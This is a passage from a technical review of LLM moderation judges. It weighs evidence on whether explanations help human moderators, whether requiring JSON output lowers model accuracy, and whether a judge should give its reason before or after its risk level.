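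The critics are right that an explanation is a poor safeguard against errors, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker. In the trivia experiment, explanations increased acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. If the same effects held for a judge that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, explanations would lead moderators to accept about 99 more correct ratings and about 5 more wrong ones. They would do net harm only if accepting a wrong rating were more than about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be true of a missed plan for an attack, but hardly ever of spam. These numbers are only illustrative, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and trained moderators know their own rules much better than that.

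#### The case where explanations helped

Overall, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors spot GPT-4's errors, but the doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it (30.4%) as without it (30.6%).

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% in the standard format. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases where the outputs in every format were equally right or equally wrong. That restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The comparison was also not clean, because the standard output averaged 63 words and sometimes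 included a brief explanation. Each of the two groups had only about two dozen doctors.

A longer answer doesn't guarantee that readers will check it more carefully. The third kind of output was a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

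#### Moderation and security

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a task much closer to content moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts through an interface modelled on Facebook's and to choose the legal provision each post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. The rest had no AI help.

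When the researchers planted an error in the AI's output, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion still chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. Near misses, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a case of hate speech, misled people the most. When the AI was right, people who saw the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, but the difference could be due to chance. The single-suggestion group was also faster, with a median time of 204 seconds against 236.

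This counts against the usual pairing of one level with one reason, but it doesn't show that the reason caused the problem, because nobody saw the suggested provision without a rationale. A suggested category can mislead people with little else to support it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A company that deleted the reason and kept the level might therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

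Wang and colleagues also measured how GPT-3's explanations changed 2,400 respondents' ratings of tweets. Explanations that called harmless tweets hateful raised the tweets' average rating from 3.16 to 3.64 on a five-point scale of hatefulness. Showing explanations for both sides left the average almost unchanged. The researchers report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but that figure is probably too high. Different people rated the tweets with and without explanations, usually three per tweet, so some verdicts would have differed even if nobody had seen an explanation.

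There is less evidence from security. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people worked with a language model on phishing and network intrusions. Some of them were misled by wrong answers that sounded confident, and they sometimes ignored correct answers that sounded cautious. If a model wrote every reason in the same confident tone, a reviewer couldn't tell from the tone which ratings were weaker.

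### The reply from checkable citations

Supporters answer that a reason can be useful wherever it came from, if a reader can check it. A moderator who can compare the quoted words with the cited rule doesn't need to know whether the quotation affected the rating. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that pointing to the relevant clause saves human moderators the work of matching a post against a complicated set of rules.

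*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the text of the relevant policy and 800 with tags on particular words, such as the target of an attack or a dehumanising comparison. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post, and the tags saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. The policy text saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt.

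The researchers deliberately included some wrong explanations, which caused no significant loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, because experienced moderators apparently weren't misled by them. But the tags didn't make the moderators more accurate either. Most of the explanations came from human annotators, because the best model available for the task would have been wrong about half the time.

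Kim and colleagues' results support the reply more directly. When the AI's answer was wrong, 21.8% of people's responses were correct if they saw the answer alone, 31.8% if it came with links to sources but no explanation, and 23.1% if it came with both. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, so the benefit of links might grow if checking took less effort. For a moderation tool, this suggests showing the quoted words and the rule prominently and keeping the judge's own argument short.

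An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself, which a risk level alone can't do. One wrong answer in the same experiment included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers with contradictions like this than on wrong answers with no explanation.

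A few lines of code can check that a quotation appears in the message and that the cited rule exists, and send the case to a moderator if either check fails. This would catch invented evidence but not a misreading. If one player writes "I'll kill you tonight" to another before an online match, the model can quote the message accurately and still rate the risk too high.

The model's reasons help moderators much more with false alarms than with dangerous messages that the model rated low. The reason for a high rating can point to something in the message. The reason for a low rating is usually that the message contains nothing dangerous, and a moderator can check that only by reading the whole message. If the software publishes messages rated low automatically, nobody will read the reason.

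*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging a justification by whether it helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is a suitable standard. Further training, larger models, rephrasing and better-calibrated confidence did not consistently improve justifications by this standard. The paper's two methods for improving them both add information that the original justification lacked. A developer may likewise have to show the full rule or an upload's file list next to the judge's reason, so that the reviewer has something independent to check it against.

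### Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept the experiments above and still disagree about whether to rely on a particular judge. Their remaining differences come down to five factual questions:

1. Does requiring JSON make the judgement worse? If it does, developers are paying for convenient output with accuracy.
2. Does the level improve when the reason comes before it? If so, the reason has a use even when nobody reads it.
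3. Does the same case get the same level when the judge sees it again? A threshold is hard to defend if a second run would put the message on the other side of it.
4. Are the levels right? A judge can repeat the same mistake perfectly.
5. Does the stated reason report what produced the level? Someone correcting the judge's errors needs to know this, even if a moderator deciding a single case can do without it.

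## Does requiring JSON make the judgement worse?

A model that answers in JSON has to work out the risk level while keeping the JSON valid, so the formatting may make its judgement worse. Researchers measure this effect by giving a model the same questions with and without a format requirement, then subtracting its accuracy with the requirement from its accuracy without it. A positive difference means that the requirement lowered accuracy.

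Nearly all the measurements come from mathematics, logic puzzles and exam questions, whose answers are easy to mark. The results may not apply to risk ratings.

### A loss on reasoning and a gain on classification

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five small or cheap models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in plain text or in an object with two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Three of the models also ran in JSON mode. These are their accuracies in per cent, in plain text and then in JSON mode:

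| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 89.3 → 47.8 | 76.6 → 29.9 | 74.7 → 65.4 |
| Choosing among 49 diagnoses | 41.6 → 84.9 | 44.1 → 51.9 | 12.0 → 22.6 |
| Judging if a sports sentence is plausible | 79.9 → 77.8 | 67.2 → 76.8 | 69.5 → 72.1 |
| Classifying stereotypes | 68.6 → 67.2 | 72.7 → 78.1 | 65.3 → 74.6 |
| Sorting financial texts into five topics | 63.5 → 66.8 | 63.0 → 66.0 | 60.3 → 54.8 |

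All three models got worse at mathematics when they had to answer in JSON, but on the classification tasks, JSON mode raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. Choosing a risk level is a classification task, so the paper that started the worry about JSON is mildly reassuring about using it for risk judgements.

Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers. That explanation is doubtful for OpenAI's JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but doesn't limit the labels. The researchers also mention errors in extracting the answer from free text, which seem a more likely problem with a list of 49 diseases.

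Some of the losses on reasoning have little to do with JSON itself. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 fell from 56.7% to 1.8% in JSON mode. It put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on mathematics when the prompt specified the fields, but 60% of those answers were unreadable. If Haiku would normally have got 86.5% of the unreadable ones right, they account for about 52 of the 63 points it lost.

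Unreadable answers can't explain all of the drop in scores. LLaMA's score on the letters task fell from 70.1% to 28.0% when the prompt asked for JSON, even though nearly all of its answers were readable.

Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally do more harm to reasoning. But when they tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a full schema, it did better than in the less strict JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks. On mathematics, it scored 94.6% in plain text, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with the schema enforced.

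### What happens when the prompts match

Kurt, an early critic, repeated the experiment on the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the answers. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recount in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that Kurt blamed the original result on prompts that weren't comparable. If the plain-text prompt explains a task better than the JSON prompt, the experiment measures the effect of the explanation as well as the format.

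Yuan and colleagues converted one prompt template into plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, so that every version asked for the same reasoning and answer. They ran GPT-4o on eight tasks with several wordings of the instructions and reported no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Yuan and colleagues reach 48 scenarios by counting 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats) at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on a task about tracking shuffled objects, and YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on the letters task.

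This is good evidence that requiring JSON doesn't cause a large, general loss of accuracy in GPT-4o, but it can't rule out smaller losses. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, and even that difference could have been due to chance, so a loss of a few points would have gone unnoticed. Two of the other tasks used German credit data, which is at least closer to a business decision than letter puzzles. Accuracy on both rose by about one point with JSON, which could also have been due to chance.

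### Is the prompt or the decoder to blame?

A developer can request JSON in the prompt and can also enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. If enforcement makes the judgement worse, the developer could turn it off, keep the request and check the output against the schema afterwards, but this won't help much if the request itself is the cause.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each model answered the same prompt with and without enforcement, where its provider supported enforcement. They gave credit for a right answer even when the format was broken, so invalid JSON did not count as bad reasoning.

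Six of the models had open weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Across 144 comparisons with free text, their accuracy was significantly worse in 72, better in 4, and not clearly different in the rest. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics (out of 48 comparisons), 26 in the puzzles, and 6 in the science questions. The science test was less likely to detect a small loss because it had 198 questions, while the others had 500 each.

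Asking for a format in the prompt caused most of the drop in scores. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a significant effect of some kind in 39. In 36 of those, the prompt alone was enough to produce it. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% without making more of them correct.

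Requiring a format may shorten the models' reasoning. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, typically by 162 tokens. Of the questions a model got right in free text, it got about a quarter wrong in a structured format. That share was above 40% where the format shortened or lengthened the answer most.

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did much better, losing little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. JSON caused them no significant loss, even when it was enforced. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano improved on the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made them work through the constraints more reliably. The older GPT-5 nano still lost 5.2 points on average without enforcement and 8.0 with it. Lee and colleagues can't say why the newer models lose less, because the companies that make them don't publish how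 they trained them.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on testing and running language models, blames the decoder instead. Verma gave three open models 200 grade-school mathematics problems and repeated the test with five random seeds. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
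| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Requesting JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered Llama's score by another 25.3 points, but Qwen's by only 1.2. The score for gpt-oss fell by 4.4 points, though this loss is less certain because its results were noisier.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Only Qwen3-8B appears in both, and most of Verma's evidence that the decoder does harm comes from Llama, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. Lee and colleagues also average over four formats and three tasks, which hides a larger effect of enforcement when models answer mathematics questions in JSON. Across their six open models, requesting JSON lowered mathematics scores by an average of 6.6 points, and requesting and enforcing it lowered them by 11.0. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B,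 lost 11.9 points when JSON was requested and 22.8 when it was also enforced, so enforcement did nearly as much harm as the request.

Asking for JSON may have hurt performance more in Lee and colleagues' study because the problems were harder. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points on their competition mathematics problems but gained 4.2 on Verma's grade-school problems, which need much less working.

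The effect may also depend on how the model was trained. Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. Nobody has a rule for predicting how much a model's answers will suffer before testing it, so a developer using a small open model should separately measure the effects of requesting JSON in the prompt and enforcing it during decoding.

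### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in one study and badly in another

Verma's first run wrongly suggested that the required format lowered accuracy by 27 points. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, although it normally gets about 92% on these problems, because Verma had left its thinking mode on and the token limit cut it off before it reached an answer. In an earlier experiment with thinking off, the same model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. With thinking on and a total limit of 256, it typically used all 256 tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

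Token limits also explain most of the disagreement about Haiku 4.5, the model in Anthropic's sample moderation code. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 1.1 points. Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that JSON lowered that accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%.

Fan used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition dataset and a far more demanding schema than Lee and colleagues, whose JSON object had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. In a 1,774-character prompt, Fan asked the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, check every step, verify the result by another method, and then give the answer.

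To check whether the extra instructions caused the loss, Fan wrote a prose version that asked for the same analysis under plain headings. Haiku scored 80.7% with it. The extra analysis appears to have lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON by another 28.

But Fan had limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses ran into that limit. No ordinary free-text response did. When Fan raised the limit, most of the loss disappeared:

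| Test of Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two fields | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| Fan, two fields | 2,048 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan, long schema | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| Fan, long schema | 4,096 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Fan, long schema | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the loss fell from 36.2 points to 4.7. JSON then did slightly better than the prose version had at the lower limit, so the apparent 28-point loss from JSON was mainly due to running out of tokens. A short schema did no harm even at 2,048 tokens. Difficulty also contributed, because hard problems take more tokens to work through. On grade-school problems, Haiku scored 96.0% with or without the long schema.

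Forty-five of the 49 truncated responses were wrong, and those 45 account for nearly all of Haiku's wrong answers with the long schema. Fan's program scored truncated responses by taking the last number in the text when the JSON didn't parse. Moderation code that calls a JSON parser would get an error instead of a wrong level, and a developer could see the errors in the logs and raise the output limit.

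GPT-4o mini is the more worrying case because its errors were complete objects with the wrong number at the end, which a program could not have detected from the answer itself. The long schema lowered its accuracy from 62.3% to 34.3%, although none of its responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit barely helped. The prose version of the same instructions gave 53.7%, so about 19 of the 28 lost points were associated with the JSON.

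Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks uses some of the limited capacity the model needs for mathematics, so a model already near its limit does worse. Fan classified 81 problems that a model solved in free text and missed with the long schema. Haiku had mostly left out reasoning steps, while GPT-4o had more often made arithmetic mistakes. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit a simpler one, that models put effort into the many fields that don't help solve the problem. Fan's schemas varied in length, nesting and number of fields together, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. With only two fields, GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0% in free text.

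Fan's main evidence that stronger models avoid the drop in score is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.7% with the long schema and 89.3% without it. But when Fan repeated the long-schema test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results in free text and with shorter schemas stayed the same. Fan suspects a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. If so, the drop caused by the format can suddenly grow without any change to the customer's code. Otherwise, Sonnet is less robust than the main result suggests.

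### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The largest losses came from formats that gave the model no space to reason before answering. When Fan asked GPT-4o to return only an answer in JSON, it got 17% of the problems right, compared with 58.7% when the object had a field for reasoning. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% to 10% when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, in which the model fills in a program's inputs. It usually filled them in without reasoning first. Some developers get their JSON this way, and for a hard judgement it is the riskiest method in these experiments.

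The obvious remedy is to let the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. For a risk judge, the first request would ask the model to assess the message in ordinary prose and end with a level. The second would give it that assessment and ask it to fill in the JSON object. Tam and colleagues tried this two-step approach in 2024 and found that most models kept their plain-text accuracy, though LLaMA occasionally made copying mistakes.

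Lee and colleagues tested the two-pass method on their six open models. It significantly improved on single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and did worse in 2. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-point loss on mathematics shrank to 1 point, and an 11-point loss on the puzzles became a 1-point gain.

Enforcing the schema seems harmless once the reasoning is complete. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models solved the letters task in free text and then put their answers into JSON. Enforcing the schema in the second step raised each model's average score by 1.1 to 2.7 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but none of the models showed the 25-point loss that Verma saw when Llama had to reason inside the enforced object.

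Fan's version needs only one request. The model solves the problem in prose, writes a separator and then produces the JSON, all in the same response. These are the accuracies on the hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON throughout | Prose, then JSON | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 87% |
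| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | over 100% |

The recovery figures overstate the delay's effect, because Fan also shortened the schema. The object after the separator contained only a restatement of the problem, the steps and the answer. Haiku had scored 86.0% with a schema of about that size and no delay, higher than the 82.0% in the table. The delay does seem to help GPT-4o mini, which scored 47.1% with a similar schema and no delay. Deleting fields is therefore a sensible first step for a developer with a long schema, since it costs nothing and shortens the responses.

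A model's hidden reasoning can serve the same purpose within one request. With thinking on, the open models in Lee and colleagues' study did about as well in structured formats as in free text on most of the reasoning tasks. Thinking improved 43 of the 72 formatted results, by 9.2 points on average, though part of that gain would have come without any format requirement. It also made 11 results worse, 8 of them on the logic puzzles. When Fan turned thinking on for Claude Opus 4.7 on a harder mathematics competition, the gap between free text and JSON narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3.

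Two passes roughly double the tokens and make the user wait for a second response. That is a lot of extra work for a filter that checks every comment on a website and finds most of them harmless. A moderation team could use a single request for ordinary posts and save the second pass for those the judge rates medium. An agent's reviewer handles far fewer cases, and a wrong approval can do a lot of damage, so two passes are easier to justify there.

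Having a program pick the level out of the prose would avoid the second request, but the program can miss the answer. In Tam and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on mathematics, a program that looked for the words "The final answer is" followed by a number gave a score of 43.7%, while using a model to read the same responses gave 75.5%. The program would do better with risk levels if the judge reliably ended on a line with one permitted word, but that kind of reliability is why developers wanted JSON.

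### How far the results apply to a risk level

Most risk ratings need little reasoning. A moderator can recognise a threat against someone's family without working through many steps, and the object in Anthropic's guide has three short fields. Judging by the evidence from mathematics, requiring JSON harms the judgement least when the object is short and the judgement is easy.

Results from tasks with short answers support this. Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points in Verma's mathematics test, but lost nothing when Verma enforced a schema on its function calls, where it only had to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. In Li's restaurant test, enforcement made the same model accept fewer unsafe orders. The three tests used different schemas, but they suggest that a loss on mathematics is not a good reason to reject constrained decoding for a classifier.

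*The Structured Output Benchmark* compares larger models with and without schema enforcement. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of individual values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. This is only weak evidence that requiring JSON doesn't harm judgement, because the models were extracting facts from 115 audio-based records and got fewer than 30% of the values right with or without enforcement. GPT-5.4 also produced valid JSON less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%).

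Long schemas can cause errors even when the task needs little reasoning. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that providers' structured output modes could lower accuracy when models filled in large or deeply nested records. None of the outputs were valid for company reports with a 369-field schema. A risk judge needs far fewer fields, but teams tend to add them, and each new score or explanation brings the object closer to Fan's long schema.

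*Capacity, Not Format* also includes law questions, which resemble moderation because the model has to apply rules to a described situation. With JSON, Haiku scored 15 points higher on law, probably because the schema made it analyse each option in turn, but 13 points lower on physics. Fan ran only 100 questions in each subject, once each, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Across law, physics and philosophy together, GPT-4o mini scored 19.3 points lower with the long schema.

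*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests the decision most like a risk judge's. Eight models had to approve or deny requests, some of which included an irrelevant emotional story. The researchers suspected that JSON might keep the story from swaying the models, so they repeated the test in free text. The story changed the approval rate by less than one percentage point in both formats. This result covers only one kind of bias and doesn't show how often the decisions were right.

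None of these experiments measured how accurately a model rates danger with and without JSON. Rating an insult or an obvious scam can reasonably be compared to easy classification. But if an agent's command decodes a string, downloads a second program and runs it with the user's passwords available, the judge has to work out what the command does, which is more like the mathematics problems on which small models lost accuracy.

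A developer can measure the cost directly by running the same labelled cases through the judge in free text and in JSON, with the same instructions and enough tokens for both. Cases that come out the same way in both formats don't affect the difference, so it depends only on those that change:

```
format cost = (b - c) / n

b = cases right only in free text
c = cases right only in JSON
n = all cases
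```

In Fan's test of Opus 4.7 without extended thinking, b was 10, c was 3 and n was 133, which gives the loss of 5.3 points. A fair coin tossed 13 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. So even a five-point loss on 133 cases could be due to chance, and a small test set can fail to reveal a loss that matters.

The dangerous cases need to be counted separately. Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, of which 30 are real threats, and JSON makes the judge miss six threats that it caught in free text. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which looks negligible, but the judge misses an extra fifth of the threats. If JSON corrects none of the errors made in free text, six is also the smallest number of new misses that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

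## Should the reason come before or after the level?

Fan's lowest scores came from formats that made a model answer before reasoning. A risk judge that fills in the level first may have the same problem, because it hasn't yet written anything about the case. Many developers therefore put the reason first. OpenAI recommends putting the level first for its moderation model, and experiments that swap the order don't clearly favour either order.

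### What the order changes

A model generates text from left to right, so each field can depend only on the prompt, the case and the fields before it. If the level comes first, the probability of the whole answer is:

```
p(level, reason | case) = p(level | case) × p(reason | case, level)
```

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, built a safety classifier that works this way. The written reason cannot have influenced the level, because it didn't exist when the model chose the level. If the reason comes first, the formula becomes:

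```
p(reason, level | case) = p(reason | case) × p(level | case, reason)
```

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes classifiers that reason before giving a verdict. When the reason comes first, the level can depend on it but doesn't have to. A model could describe a message as harmless and still rate it high risk.

Suppose a judge has to rate the message "I'll be outside your school at three. Bring the twenty pounds." The sender could be a bully demanding money or a friend collecting a debt. Here are two invented answers, one in each order:

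```
{"risk_level": "high",
 "reason": "The sender demands money and will wait outside the school."}

{"reason": "Two people are meeting so that one can repay twenty pounds.",
 "risk_level": "low"}
```

In the first answer, the model chose "high" straight from the message and then gave a reason to support it, while in the second it interpreted the message first and then chose a level to match. The second order isn't necessarily better, because if the sender is a bully, the model's interpretation was wrong and led it to the wrong level.

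Suppose that, when the reason comes first, the model describes a threat in 60% of runs and then chooses "high" with probability 0.9. In the other 40%, it describes a debt and chooses "high" with probability 0.1. It therefore rates the message high in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of runs. If it also chose "high" in 58% of runs with the level first, the order would make no difference to the average. A perfectly consistent model would behave this way, but language models aren't guaranteed to be consistent.

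As Na points out, the reason adds no information, because the model generates it from the case. The reason can help only by making the decision easier to work out.

### Why OpenAI says to decide first

The advice to put the reason first comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. The template for judges in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts step-by-step analysis before the score. The JSON schemas in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) list `thought` before `answer`, even for multiple-choice questions. But Na cites research by Sprague and colleagues in which chain of thought gave large gains almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks, and most risk ratings don't fall into either category.

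In the guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI and ROOST tell developers to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly". They want a justification of one or two sentences, or a few bullet points, without step-by-step reasoning. Their sample object starts with `violation` and ends with `rationale`.

This looks like advice to answer before thinking, but gpt-oss-safeguard has already worked through the policy in a separate reasoning channel before it starts the object. If h is that hidden reasoning, the formula has three parts:

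```
p(h, level, reason | case)
  = p(h | case) × p(level | case, h) × p(reason | case, h, level)
```

Even when the level is the first field, it depends on h. The rationale is a summary written later for the reader, so putting it last should do little harm. A developer who wants the model to think harder can raise its reasoning effort from medium, the default, to high, which gives the model far more room to reason than a two-sentence field would.

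The same advice is riskier for a model without hidden reasoning. With Anthropic's moderation prompt, which also puts the level first, Haiku 4.5 by default writes the digit without reasoning first, while Haiku 5.5 can reason before it answers. Switching between them can therefore change how the judge reaches its level, even though the JSON looks the same.

### Swapping the order without hidden reasoning

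Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran an early test on ChatGPT. It rated news summaries and chat replies, each on four qualities such as coherence, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. Averaged over the eight qualities, these were the correlations:

| What the prompt asked for | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
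| A number only | 0.39 |
| An answer to an open question | 0.49 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.52 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.56 |

Analysis first did better on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better than the other.

Asking for an explanation afterwards was surprisingly helpful, since ChatGPT had not yet written it when it chose the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. But the open question helped nearly as much, even though ChatGPT usually answered it with just a number, so the wording of the prompt may account for most of the gain. Removing the reason field can therefore change the levels even if the reason came last, and the judge needs testing again afterwards.

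The order mattered more in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), where putting the analysis before the rating gave better results on 85% of the evaluation metrics. When the rating came first, it did not always match the reason that followed. A mismatch can be useful, because a moderator who sees "low" next to a description of a threat knows to look again. A model that writes the reason first will probably produce fewer mismatches, but its levels could still be wrong.

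#### The same conversations, different scores

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested a format very close to a JSON risk assessment. Four GPT models rated 25 sets of AI-generated conversations from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems) and returned an object with the fields `score` and `reasons`. The researchers tested both field orders, running each ten times.

An older version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first. The average for one version of GPT-3.5 rose from 4.66 to 5.78, while the average for a newer GPT-4 barely changed, from 7.69 to 7.54. The order had no consistent effect on the spread of the scores. The standard deviation rose from 1.11 to 1.22 for the older GPT-4 and from 1.15 to 1.42 for GPT-3.5, but fell from 1.06 to 0.95 for the newer GPT-4.

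Chen and colleagues suspect that giving reasons first makes the evaluation more comprehensive. But they didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores could equally be exaggerated. The differences shrank when they removed a set of special rules from the prompt. One of these rules told the model to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact, and listing the problems first may have helped the models apply it.

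A developer who swaps the fields should expect to reset any thresholds. If the software sent every conversation scoring 5 or more to a moderator, the older GPT-4's average score would have crossed that threshold even though the conversations were the same.

#### A recent test where reason first did worst

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, had three Qwen models rate users' satisfaction with chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. Both orders used the same instructions, which told the model to think of a one-sentence rationale and base the score on it. Only the order of the output changed. A third prompt asked for the score alone. The table shows agreement with human experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

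| Model | Reason first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

Putting the reason first gave the lowest agreement for all three models. For Qwen3-14B, the difference between the two orders is too small to mean much, since its best result varied by about 0.03 between parts of the data. The drop for Qwen2.5-14B is far too large to dismiss that way.

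Qwen2.5-14B's correlation with the experts fell from 0.577 to 0.476, much less than its agreement did. Alpha drops when a judge's scores are all too high or too low, but correlation doesn't. The model probably still put many of the conversations in roughly the right order but used the scale differently from the experts, which would be enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable.

Sun and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-14B did worse with reasoning because its limited ability led it to invent justifications. They attribute Qwen2.5-14B's much larger drop solely to the output format. Qwen3-Max got its best result when it wrote the score before the rationale, so that result doesn't confirm, as they say it does, that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps. At most, the instruction to think of a rationale helped.

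The models appear to have answered without hidden reasoning, since Sun and colleagues describe the score-only prompt as producing a single token. They tested these prompts as baselines for their own method, in plain text rather than JSON. A one-sentence rationale is also a weak test of putting the reasoning first, because it commits the model to an interpretation with little room to reason toward one.

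### Does reasoning help with safety labels?

Several experiments use tasks closer to risk rating, but they compare reasoning before the label with no reasoning at all. They are still relevant because a judge that has no hidden reasoning and puts the level first also chooses the level before writing any analysis.

Na trained two versions of the same small Llama model on 127,465 safety examples. One learned to write its reasoning before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On T5, another small model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have had trouble generating a verdict after a long text.

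The reasoning seems to have had little influence on the verdict. When Na generated the reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na also used the model's internal state to estimate how strongly it favoured "harmful", and the estimate was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. These are small models trained on one kind of reasoning, and Na warns that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. A policy with several interacting rules might give different results.

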